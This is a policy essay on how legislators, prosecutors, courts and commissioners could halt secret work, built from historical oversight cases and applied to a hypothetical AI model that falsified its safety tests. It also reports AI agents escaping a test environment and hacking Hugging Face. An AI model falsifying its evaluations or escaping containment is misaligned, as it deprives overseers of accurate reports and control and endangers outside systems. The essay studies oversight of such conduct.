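In December 1981 President Reagan approved support for the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, had doubts from the start. Over the next five years Congress passed a series of limits on this support, known as the Boland Amendments. A White House counsel's memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* files sets out their texts.

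| In force | Rule on money for the Contras |
|---|---|
| December 1982 to December 1983 | No CIA or Defense Department money "for the purpose of" overthrowing Nicaragua's government or provoking a war between Nicaragua and Honduras |
| December 1983 to October 1984 | At most $24 million for military support |
| October 1984 to December 1985 | No money for military support, direct or indirect; $27 million in humanitarian aid from August 1985 |
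| December 1985 to October 1986 | Communications equipment, training and intelligence advice allowed, other military support still barred |
| From October 1986 | $100 million, including military aid |

The words "for the purpose of" made the first ban very weak. Boland had added it to the intelligence bill as a classified amendment, then offered it in public to replace a stricter ban on any support for military activity in or against Nicaragua. Senator Chris Dodd warned that there were many ways round it. The Contras plainly wanted to overthrow the government, but Reagan said in April 1983 that the United States did not, and that its aim was to stop weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador. Boland and the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee both had access to the secret programme, but Boland thought there was a violation and the chairman found none.

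The ban of October 1984 dealt with this by also covering any spending that "would have the effect" of supporting the war. It applied to the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities". The CIA ordered its officers to stop helping the Contras. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who coordinate policy for the President, took over keeping the Contras supplied, especially Oliver North, a Marine officer. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and more came from private donors and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran.

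Government lawyers disagreed on whether the ban covered the NSC staff. According to the memorandum, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it did. The Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the President, had said in September 1985 that it did not, though North might have been covered because the Defense Department was paying his salary. A White House paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library argues more broadly that the law restricted agencies' spending, not officials' actions, so asking foreign leaders for money was legal. An encyclopedia entry, *Boland Amendment*, counters that Reagan signed the ban each year without suggesting to his officials that he was exempt.

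Congressional oversight failed to uncover the operation. In 1985 newspapers described North's role and members of Congress asked about it, but the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured them in writing that his staff were obeying the law. North gave members of the House intelligence committee similar assurances in August 1986. That October, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras and captured an American from its crew. A month later a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales to Iran, and the Attorney General then announced that some of the proceeds had gone to the Contras. Several officials later faced prosecution, mostly for deceiving Congress and investigators.

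Congress tightened the rules in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a finding must be in writing, cannot approve an action after the fact, and must specify whether outsiders will help pay for it. If Congress did not appropriate the money, intelligence agencies may spend it only on activities reported to the committees. Agencies can therefore still use foreign funding, but officials can no longer lawfully hide it from the committees.

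### Total Information Awareness

Congress drafted its next well-known ban more carefully. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for spotting terrorist plots from patterns in travel, financial, medical and other records. Its head was John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane as Reagan's national security adviser and resigned over Iran-Contra. Its research projects had $137.5 million in the 2003 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

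Congress first put a fence on funding for Total Information Awareness. Under an amendment by Senator Wyden, passed in February 2003, the programme would lose its funds unless the Pentagon delivered a detailed report by 20 May. The Pentagon delivered the report that day, having renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. This fence worked better than the one on Hegseth's travel, probably because it put the programme itself at risk.

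Despite the report, Congress banned spending on TIA in September 2003, in a provision printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). On its face, the ban left no way to continue the work in secret. It covered money from "this or any other Act", both of the programme's names, "any successor program" in any federal department, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. The negotiators also ordered Poindexter's office to close immediately.

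But the same provision exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. These tools were described in a classified annex and funded through the secret intelligence budget. Agencies could use them only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted overseas or against people who were not US citizens.

Five months later, Sniffen (2004) reported in the Associated Press article *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. Congressional officials would not say which ones. Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million programme at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office inside the NSA's headquarters. At least six of its contractors had also worked for Poindexter. Secrecy News (2003) had already reported that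 this programme was progressing quietly without a polarising figure in charge.

The names of the surviving projects became public later. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported that two of the most important parts of TIA had moved to ARDA, often under the same contracts. The prototype that tied the system together, begun under a $19 million contract, had become "Basketball". Genoa II had become "Topsail", and received a further $3.7 million contract in October 2005. The magazine relied on internal emails, unnamed intelligence sources, and public contract documents that described the renamed projects in almost the same words as before. Although Wyden sat on the intelligence committee, in February 2006 he was still asking officials at a public hearing whether the work had continued elsewhere. The director of national intelligence did not know, and his deputy offered to answer in closed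 session.

Steven Aftergood called the affair a "shell game". Some of it was probably legal, because Congress had agreed in the classified annex to keep paying for part of the research, but only someone who has read the annex could tell whether Basketball and Topsail fell within the exception. The public ban closed the office, and one contractor told Sniffen that it had left his company's budget short by a seven-figure sum. By early 2006 Topsail was also being shut down for lack of money.

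Moving the work may have made it less safe. According to National Journal, ARDA might have scaled back or dropped the prototype's privacy protections. David Sobel, a privacy lawyer, had predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead* that closing the office would drive data mining "underground". A ban on a classified AI programme could also make the work less safe if the model moved to another agency without the people testing it.

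### Cutting off the classified programme

In version A, public money pays for the model that falsified its tests, so Congress can withdraw it. The main difficulty is time. The federal financial year begins on 1 October, and the bills for it start with a presidential budget due the previous February. Committees revise them through the spring and summer, and often finish late. Three of the four main committees had acted on the 2027 defence budget when McDougall (2026) reviewed it in August in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*. The draft bill from the fourth, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), is dated 15 November, six weeks into the year it was meant to fund.

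If an overseer found the problem in December while a spending bill was still moving through Congress, Congress could add a ban to the bill, and the ban could become law within weeks. If the bill had just passed, the next regular chance would be the spending bill for the year starting the following October, at least nine months away and probably more. A model that does AI research could help train a successor in that time. Congress could pass a separate bill sooner, but the President would have less reason to sign it.

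Deadlock would also favour the programme. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps existing programmes running at roughly the old rate. The armed forces operated under one for all of the 2025 financial year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Defence research money normally stays available for two years, so a ban on new money alone would leave the agency with some of the old.

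The two historical cases suggest that the ban should forbid any agency from using the model for any purpose, with money from any act. It should cover models trained with the falsifying model's help, as the TIA ban covered successors. It should also cover free access, because agencies could otherwise still use the model without paying for it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for a dollar, so a developer might well be willing to supply a model without congressional funding, as Saudi Arabia supplied money to the Contras. Any classified exception would need close reading.

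A fence might be easier to pass, and the agency could satisfy it without waiting for another statute. It could bar all spending on running the model except for new tests, until:

- an outside team with access to the model and its logs had rerun the falsified tests;
- the agency's inspector general had certified that the results were genuine;
- the head of the agency had sent the results to both intelligence committees and explained who had known about the falsification.

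The condition should be something the agency does, since *Chadha* rules out making the money depend on a committee's approval. The fence should also freeze all the operating money. Running a trained model usually costs much less than training it, so an agency that lost a quarter of its budget could probably keep using the model and cut something else.

Overseers may get faster results by threatening a cut than by making one. Agencies often need the committees' goodwill to move money during the year, and a committee chair can telephone the head of an agency the same afternoon. This is probably the most useful form of the power in version A, but it depends on whether a chair wants the work to stop and on who knows about it. If only the Gang of Eight knew, they would be as stuck as Rockefeller was. Boland's classified amendment shows that Congress can legislate in secret, but his whole committee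 knew about the Contras.

### Cutting off the company

In version B the developer pays for the model with its own money, so Congress has no appropriation to withhold. Its closest substitute is to stop the government from buying the developer's products. How much that would hurt the developer depends on how much the government buys.

Anthropic is a useful test case because its figures are public and it has lost government business. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million over two years. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) repeats the $200 million figure. The company's securities filing of November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

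| Federal business lost in one quarter | Share of revenue, third quarter 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million (the contract spread evenly over two years) | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| $200 million (the whole contract at once) | 14% | 1.2% |
| $250 million (ten such contracts, spread evenly) | 18% | 1.5% |

At its 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic earned the full value of the contract about every 26 hours. The table excludes sales to other agencies and to defence contractors, and its last row is a guess at a much larger federal business. Losing even that business would cost the company less than one and a half days' revenue each quarter. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the government would be much more exposed.

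### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

A procurement ban is stronger if it also applies to the government's contractors. The Pentagon imposed such a ban on Anthropic in March 2026 by designating the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over terms of use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

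On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that he gave the order in a social media post that cited no legal authority. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

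Two courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth had used two statutes. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguished two designations. It challenged the first, made under defence procurement law, in a federal court in California. The challenge to the second, made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, went straight to the appeals court in Washington, DC. The California judge suspended the first designation in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Pentagon continued to treat Anthropic as a risk, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

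The Washington court refused in April to pause the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, so it remains in force for now. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems was a national security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

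The case shows that the government can exclude a leading AI developer within days. But it did so because the company refused its terms, not because of any safety test or failure. The majority's reasoning could even discourage safety measures, since a developer that can restrict or change a model after delivery may look riskier to its customer.

It is also unclear whether the 2018 law would cover version B. The law concerns the risk of sabotage or manipulation of products the government uses, but the falsifying model is not for sale. An official could argue that the model might have tampered with products it helped to build, and a court that followed the September ruling might well defer to that judgement. The executive would still make the decision, and an overseer could only recommend it, unless Congress passed its own procurement ban triggered by falsified tests.

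Such a ban would make the developer choose between suspending the model and losing its federal customers. Anthropic faced a similar choice in February and gave up the customers. It earned record revenue of $17 billion in the quarter when the 180 days ran out. A company whose unreleased model was speeding up its research would have a strong commercial reason to do the same. If it did, the government would lose access to the company's products while the internal use continued.

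## Referral to prosecutors and regulators

An overseer who cannot publish a secret or cut off funding for the secret work may still be able to report a crime. A referral passes evidence of a possible offence to a prosecutor or an enforcement agency, which decides what to do with it. Prosecutors can hold clearances, so a referral need not expose the secret. An inspector general can also make a referral without a vote or a President's signature.

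### Who must refer and who may

Inspectors general have the clearest duty. By law they must report promptly to the Attorney General whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law. The heads of agencies must report suspected crimes by government employees, and intelligence agencies must also report certain crimes by outsiders. Under much looser rules that lasted about twenty years from 1954, the Justice Department let the CIA decide whether to report its own people, and the CIA could stay silent if a prosecution might expose secrets.

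The President's Intelligence Oversight Board is a small panel of presidential appointees that reviews reports of illegal intelligence activity. President Ford created it in 1976. In 1985, the board thought the Contra ban did not cover the NSC staff. President George W. Bush took away its power to refer cases to the Attorney General in 2008, and President Obama restored it the next year. The board is a weak check on the president because a president can remove its powers by executive order.

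Congressional committees may refer any matter they choose, but their referrals are not binding. A committee's letter to the Attorney General gets more attention than a citizen's letter but has the same legal force. When a whole chamber votes to certify that a witness is in contempt, the statute gives the federal prosecutor a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury. Even then, the Justice Department has sometimes declined to do so.

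A referral leads to a conviction only if an offence exists, a prosecutor chooses to act, and the evidence is usable in court.

### The offence: Richard Helms

In February 1973 Richard Helms, who had just left his post as CIA director, testified under oath to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A senator asked whether the agency had tried to overthrow the government of Chile, and Helms said it had not. But President Nixon had ordered the CIA in 1970 to keep the socialist Salvador Allende from taking office as president, and the agency had spent millions of dollars working against him.

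The CIA itself referred the matter to the Justice Department at the end of 1974, under a later director, William Colby. In October 1977, about three months before the deadline for charges, Helms pleaded no contest to two misdemeanour counts of failing to testify fully to Congress. The judge gave him a suspended two-year sentence and a $2,000 fine, and retired CIA officers collected money to pay the fine.

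Helms's offence was misleading the senators. The operation in Chile broke no criminal statute that prosecutors were prepared to use, so a referral about it would probably not have led to charges. Much secret AI work is in the same position. No federal statute appears to make it a crime to keep using a model that has failed its safety tests, but lying about the tests could be a crime, depending on who is lied to.

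### The prosecutor: the CIA and the Senate in 2014

Prosecutors can decline a case for almost any reason, and courts very rarely review the decision. The dispute over the Senate's report on CIA detention led to two referrals, and the Justice Department declined both.

In January 2014 CIA employees searched computers that Senate Intelligence Committee staff were using at a CIA site, to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of the committee's harshest conclusions. The CIA's inspector general referred the search to the Justice Department. The agency's acting general counsel then referred the Senate staff to the department, suggesting that they might have committed a crime in getting the review. Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that this lawyer's name appeared more than 1,600 times in the committee's report, and that the referral might be an attempt to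 intimidate her staff.

In July the department said it had not found enough evidence to open a criminal investigation of either side. Three weeks later the inspector general concluded that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the referral against the Senate staff was based on inaccurate information. The CIA's director apologised to the committee's leaders, and a review board recommended no punishment. The Senate staff had by then spent several months as possible suspects, which is a risk for anyone who handles a secret programme's documents while investigating it.

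The problem is worse when the President supports the work, because the Attorney General answers to the President. If Rockefeller had wanted to refer the NSA's wiretapping in 2003, his letter would have gone to an Attorney General who was regularly certifying the programme as lawful. In 2006 the Justice Department office that investigates the department's own lawyers tried to examine their part in approving the programme. It had to close the inquiry because President Bush refused its investigators the necessary clearances, though he granted them the following year. A statute once allowed a panel of judges to appoint an independent counsel for cases against senior officials, but Congress let it expire in 1999.

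### The evidence: Joseph Fernandez

Defendants in secret cases can gain leverage by saying that a fair trial will require them to reveal classified information, since the government may drop the case to protect it. Lawyers call this "graymail". The claim may be sincere, because a defendant may need a secret document to prove innocence.

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to make the problem more manageable. The defence must tell the court before trial which secrets it expects to reveal. The judge decides in a closed hearing whether they are relevant and admissible. If they are, the government may offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or an admission of the facts the secrets would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If it does not, the Attorney General can still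 forbid disclosure, but the judge will then normally dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty on the prosecution, such as dismissing particular counts.

The Act let prosecutors see the problem earlier but did not remove it, as the case of Joseph Fernandez showed. Fernandez had been the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica and had helped with the flights that supplied the Contras. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel for Iran-Contra, charged him with obstruction and with having made false statements in early 1987 to official inquiries, including one by the CIA's inspector general. The law covered the alleged conduct, and Walsh was eager to prosecute.

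The trial judge ruled that Fernandez could use evidence about the location of CIA stations in Latin America and about three CIA programmes in Costa Rica. Fernandez argued that this evidence would help show that his statements were true and that others at the agency knew about the flights. The judge rejected the government's substitutes as inadequate. In November 1989 Attorney General Dick Thornburgh barred disclosure of the evidence, and the judge dismissed every charge. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Fernandez* (1990). Walsh complained that some of the supposed secrets were already public. Walsh decided whom to charge independently of the President, but the President's Attorney General could still block disclosure of the evidence.

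Overseers can also spoil a prosecution themselves. Congress gave Oliver North limited immunity so that he would testify at its televised hearings in 1987. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because witnesses might have drawn on his protected testimony. Walsh eventually dropped the case.

A trial over the falsified tests in version A, the classified programme, would risk the same problem. The defence would probably ask for the model's logs, the design of the tests, and the results of comparable models elsewhere in government, all of which might be classified. In version B the evidence would mostly be trade secrets, which are easier to handle because a judge can order the lawyers to keep them confidential and the Attorney General has no veto. But the Act could apply to the company's case too if the evidence came from a classified federal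 review.

### Which laws the falsified tests might break

A model cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to examine what people did once they knew about the falsification. The most likely federal offence is knowingly making a false statement about something important to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. In version A, an official or contractor who knew the results were false and sent them to whoever decides on the programme's future would probably have committed it. They would face less legal risk if they said nothing, because concealment generally counts only where the law imposes a duty to disclose. If a contractor billed the government for a model it had certified as properly tested, the government could also sue for three times its losses.

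In version B, managers would commit the same offence if they gave the false results to federal officials in a classified review, even if the company had volunteered for it. A company that never submitted the model would be in less legal danger because it would have told the government nothing. This creates an awkward incentive not to cooperate, since the developers that cooperate most make the most statements that could turn out to be criminal.

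Computer-crime law is a poor fit, because the federal statute punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and the model falsified its results on machines that its developer owns. Even if it had broken into someone else's machines, a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, some legal experts told Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, because the systems in such break-ins acted autonomously and nobody has shown that their makers designed them to hack. Existing law may offer no clear-cut answer, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).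 The bill would help with a model that attacks outsiders, but it probably would not cover one that cheats only its own developer.

A false report could still violate civil law, including state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to report on safety. Consumer protection law could also apply if the developer had told customers that it suspends any model that fails its tests. Regulators would find it harder to allege deception if the developer had made no such promise, but they can also challenge conduct as unfair.

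### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now testing in a lawsuit how far civil law applies to a developer's internal work. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models, AI agents running on them escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

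Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He argues that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards while assuring the public that it had them. He also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine for conditions that endanger the community at large, such as pollution. He argues that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

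California wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case was less than three weeks old at the start of December.

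An order about how OpenAI contains its test models would matter more than the penalties, because it would change internal work directly, which none of the prosecutions described above did. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be little more than $200,000. It would be far larger if a court counted violations by the number of people misled, as it might.

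The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering Bonta's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a separate demand for information by 15 states. A cleared overseer could be most useful in getting evidence, because someone who had already seen the logs could tell an enforcement agency which records to demand, or at least that they exist, provided the secrecy rules allowed the referral.

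Private groups are also asking for injunctions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a broader suit by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that none of the companies has a realistic plan for preventing harm from its models. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

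All these suits are easier to argue because agents reached computers outside the companies. In version B, nobody outside the company has been harmed yet. A state could argue that a model with falsified tests endangers the public, but it would be asking a judge to act on a prediction, and the company would reply that an internal research tool threatens no one.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

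The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is at an earlier stage. It opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry's legal basis is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

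On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could force it to change the design of its models. The FTC has not announced charges against either company over these incidents, so it is not yet seeking any relief.

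One official told the New York Post that the FTC was not asking the companies to stop or change anything while it investigated, according to 杨 in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*. The same article reports that President Trump had suggested violations would go quickly to the Justice Department. The FTC can bring civil cases itself, but it would need the Justice Department to bring a criminal one.

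### How long it takes

| Case | Conduct | Result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helms | Testimony, February 1973 | Sentence, November 1977 | 4 years 9 months |
| Fernandez | Alleged false statements, early 1987 | Dismissal, November 1989 | Nearly 3 years |
| CIA search of Senate files | January 2014 | Justice Department declines, July 2014 | 6 months |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | California sues, November 2026 | 4 months |

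The two fastest entries, a refusal and the start of a lawsuit, each took months. Criminal charges would not require anyone to switch off the model in the meantime, and investigators with a search warrant can copy the logs while the model keeps running.

The prospect of a referral might still change what managers do. Prison is a stronger deterrent to individuals than fines are to companies, and a manager who must sign a statement about test results has a personal reason to check them. Referral deters people less when they see the offence as an act of loyalty. Helms's lawyer, for example, said his client would wear the conviction like a badge of honour.

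To stop the work, someone must persuade a court to grant an injunction. An ordinary injunction comes at the end of a case, which can take many years. California counties began a public nuisance suit over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers settled it in 2019. An FTC order against a company's own use of AI also came late. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security in its shops, but the agency's complaint covered use that had ended in 2020.

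A preliminary injunction is faster and can take effect within days or weeks, before any trial. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. In version B, a state attorney general who had the model's logs and a false report the state had received would have a reasonable chance of getting an order against further false reports. An order to suspend the model would be harder to get, because the judge would have to connect the reporting violation to a danger from using the model.

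In version A, there may be nobody to bring the case. The Justice Department does not normally sue another agency to stop a programme that the President supports, and a private group would have to prove that it is being harmed by a programme it cannot see. Courts are also wary of interfering with defence work. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, despite evidence that it could injure whales, and deferred to senior officers about what the training required.

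## Halt orders issued in secret by courts, commissions and bank supervisors

Ordinary courts are wary of stopping secret defence work, but judges and officials who work in secret have sometimes done it. An overseer can try to stop work in four ways. Any overseer can recommend a stop, which leaves the decision with the people running the work. Overseers with approval power can refuse permission before the work starts or let existing permission lapse at renewal. A few can issue a halt order against work already under way.

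### The telephone records case of 2009

The federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rule in secret on government surveillance requests, usually after hearing only the government's side. In May 2006 the court approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Snowden exposed seven years later. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order*, the programme had begun after the September 2001 attacks on the executive's authority alone. From 2006 the court ordered telephone companies to supply the records, and the government had to seek a new order about every 90 days.

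Under the court's most important condition, an NSA analyst could search the records with a telephone number only if specific facts gave rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was connected to particular terrorist groups.

The NSA broke this rule every day from the start. It kept an "alert list" of numbers of interest to its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared the list with each day's incoming records. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in mid-January, about 11 per cent, had the required approval. An internal NSA review found the same number. In August 2006 the NSA had told the court that all the foreign numbers on the list met the standard, and it gave a similar description in every later report.

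The court learned of this from the Justice Department, according to documents that Burton (2009), a department official, sent to Congress that March. Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 and asked the agency to confirm what they had heard about the alert list. They notified the court on 15 January. The NSA tried to repair the software but loaded the wrong list of numbers, and it shut the whole process down on 24 January.

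Judge Reggie Walton demanded to know who had been aware of the violation and why the NSA's internal reviewers had missed it. He also asked whether he should punish anyone for contempt or refer the matter to investigators. The government admitted that its descriptions had been inaccurate but argued that the court did not need to do anything more. It explained that some NSA staff had thought the rule covered only records already in the agency's archive. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The agency also said that a lawyer had asked colleagues to check the first description before it went to the court, that nobody had corrected it, and that no single person fully understood the system.

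More violations emerged. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had unknowingly searched these records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. The NSA changed its software to prevent this, but two analysts then used another 280 unchecked numbers between December and late January. The court learned from the US government's *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009), dated 26 February, that a second automated tool had been searching the records without the required approvals since May 2006.

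Walton concluded that the protections had "never functioned effectively". His order of 2 March split the programme in two:

- The telephone companies went on delivering records and the NSA went on storing them.
- Analysts lost access to the records for intelligence work. Only technical staff could open them, to check the data and to build and test safeguards.
- The government could ask the court for permission to search with a particular number.
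- If a human life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search first, but it had to explain itself to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

Walton let collection continue because the government repeatedly insisted that it was vital to national security, though he was not entirely convinced. In almost three years the programme had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government pointed to three preliminary investigations that had followed. To regain access, the government had to finish a full technical review of the system, report every violation it found, and swear that it had tested its repairs and they worked. It also had to propose new rules for searches and supply a sworn statement from the director of the FBI about the programme's value.

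The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order BR 09-01* (2009) included the restriction when the programme next came up for renewal. The government filed its review in August, and the court restored normal access on 3 September, six months after removing it. The court's *Primary Order* of that day let 23 designated NSA officials approve numbers themselves again. In return, the government had to report each week on whom it had shared results with, carry out spot checks, and get the court's approval before automating any searches. Twenty days later, the NSA told the court that it had mishandled search results again. Walton was "deeply troubled" and called a hearing, but the court did not go back to requiring its approval for each search.

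This was an impressive use of power by a court with no inspectors, but the case gives little reason to rely on such a court. Walton wrote that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme, and for more than two and a half years the government had monitored it badly. The judges had repeatedly renewed the programme based on a false description. When Clapper released the file in 2013 as director of national intelligence, he stressed in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501* that the NSA had found the violations and reported them promptly. That is fair for January 2009, but the earlier violations went unreported because no one who understood the list had checked it against the court's rule.

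### The internet records programme lapses

The same court had also approved bulk collection of internet metadata, such as the addressing information on emails, since 2004, but in this case an approval lapsed. Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court explained how this happened in a later opinion. In 2009 the government assured Walton that its systems collected only the kinds of data the court had authorised. The NSA then discovered that the systems had been collecting other kinds from the beginning, and that almost every record contained some. The agency's full review of the programme had recently failed to find this.

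The government stopped using the data and sent Walton a draft application for renewal. He raised concerns about its merits, and the government decided not to file a final version, so the authority expired. Walton also barred the government from using the records it already held, again with an exception for imminent threats to life. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)*, the authority lapsed in autumn 2009 and Bates approved a revised application in part the following July, so collection under the programme stopped for most of a year.

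Walton had been unwilling to order an end to the collection of telephone records, yet the collection of internet records ended without such an order. The cases differ in that the telephone violations mostly concerned searches, while the internet violation cast doubt on the collection itself. Still, the comparison suggests that an overseer can stop a program much more easily by withholding a signature than by ordering it to end. A court's refusal rate is also a poor measure of its power, because it leaves out applications that the government never files, such as the one Walton might have refused.

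### MI5 and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner

In Britain, the domestic security service, MI5, needs a warrant to intercept communications or hack into a device. The Home Secretary issues it, and a judicial commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must normally approve it before it takes effect. MI5 must then limit who sees and copies the material, and destroy it once there is no reason to keep it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads the judicial commissioners and, unlike the American court, has a staff of inspectors.

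In 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, that it could not be sure it was following the storage rules in one of its computer systems. It did not reliably know where material was, who had copied it, or whether staff had deleted it on time. *Applications for approval of warrants by the Home Office* (Fulford, 2019) says MI5's management board understood the problem by January 2018 at the latest. In October 2018 a paper for the executive board warned that the commissioner might refuse further warrants until MI5 had fixed it. According to the paper, MI5 was expected to brief its overseers, but the list of actions did not include a briefing.

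MI5 first hinted at the problem in a letter of 21 February 2019. It briefed Fulford in person six days later and collected its slides before he left. He asked for a written account, received it on 11 March, and sent inspectors a week later. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence agencies, later recorded MI5's admission that it should have reported the failures from 2016.

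On 5 April Fulford had to decide whether MI5 could be trusted with newly collected material. He found that earlier warrants had rested on wrong assurances, which MI5 should never have given. But MI5 had begun to fix the problems, and he accepted that it could now handle new material lawfully, provided he could check that it did. He demanded frequent inspections, with direct access to staff, and said the system was in effect in "special measures", a British term for close supervision of a failing school or hospital. He warned that the commissioners would probably refuse future warrants if MI5 could not keep reassuring them.

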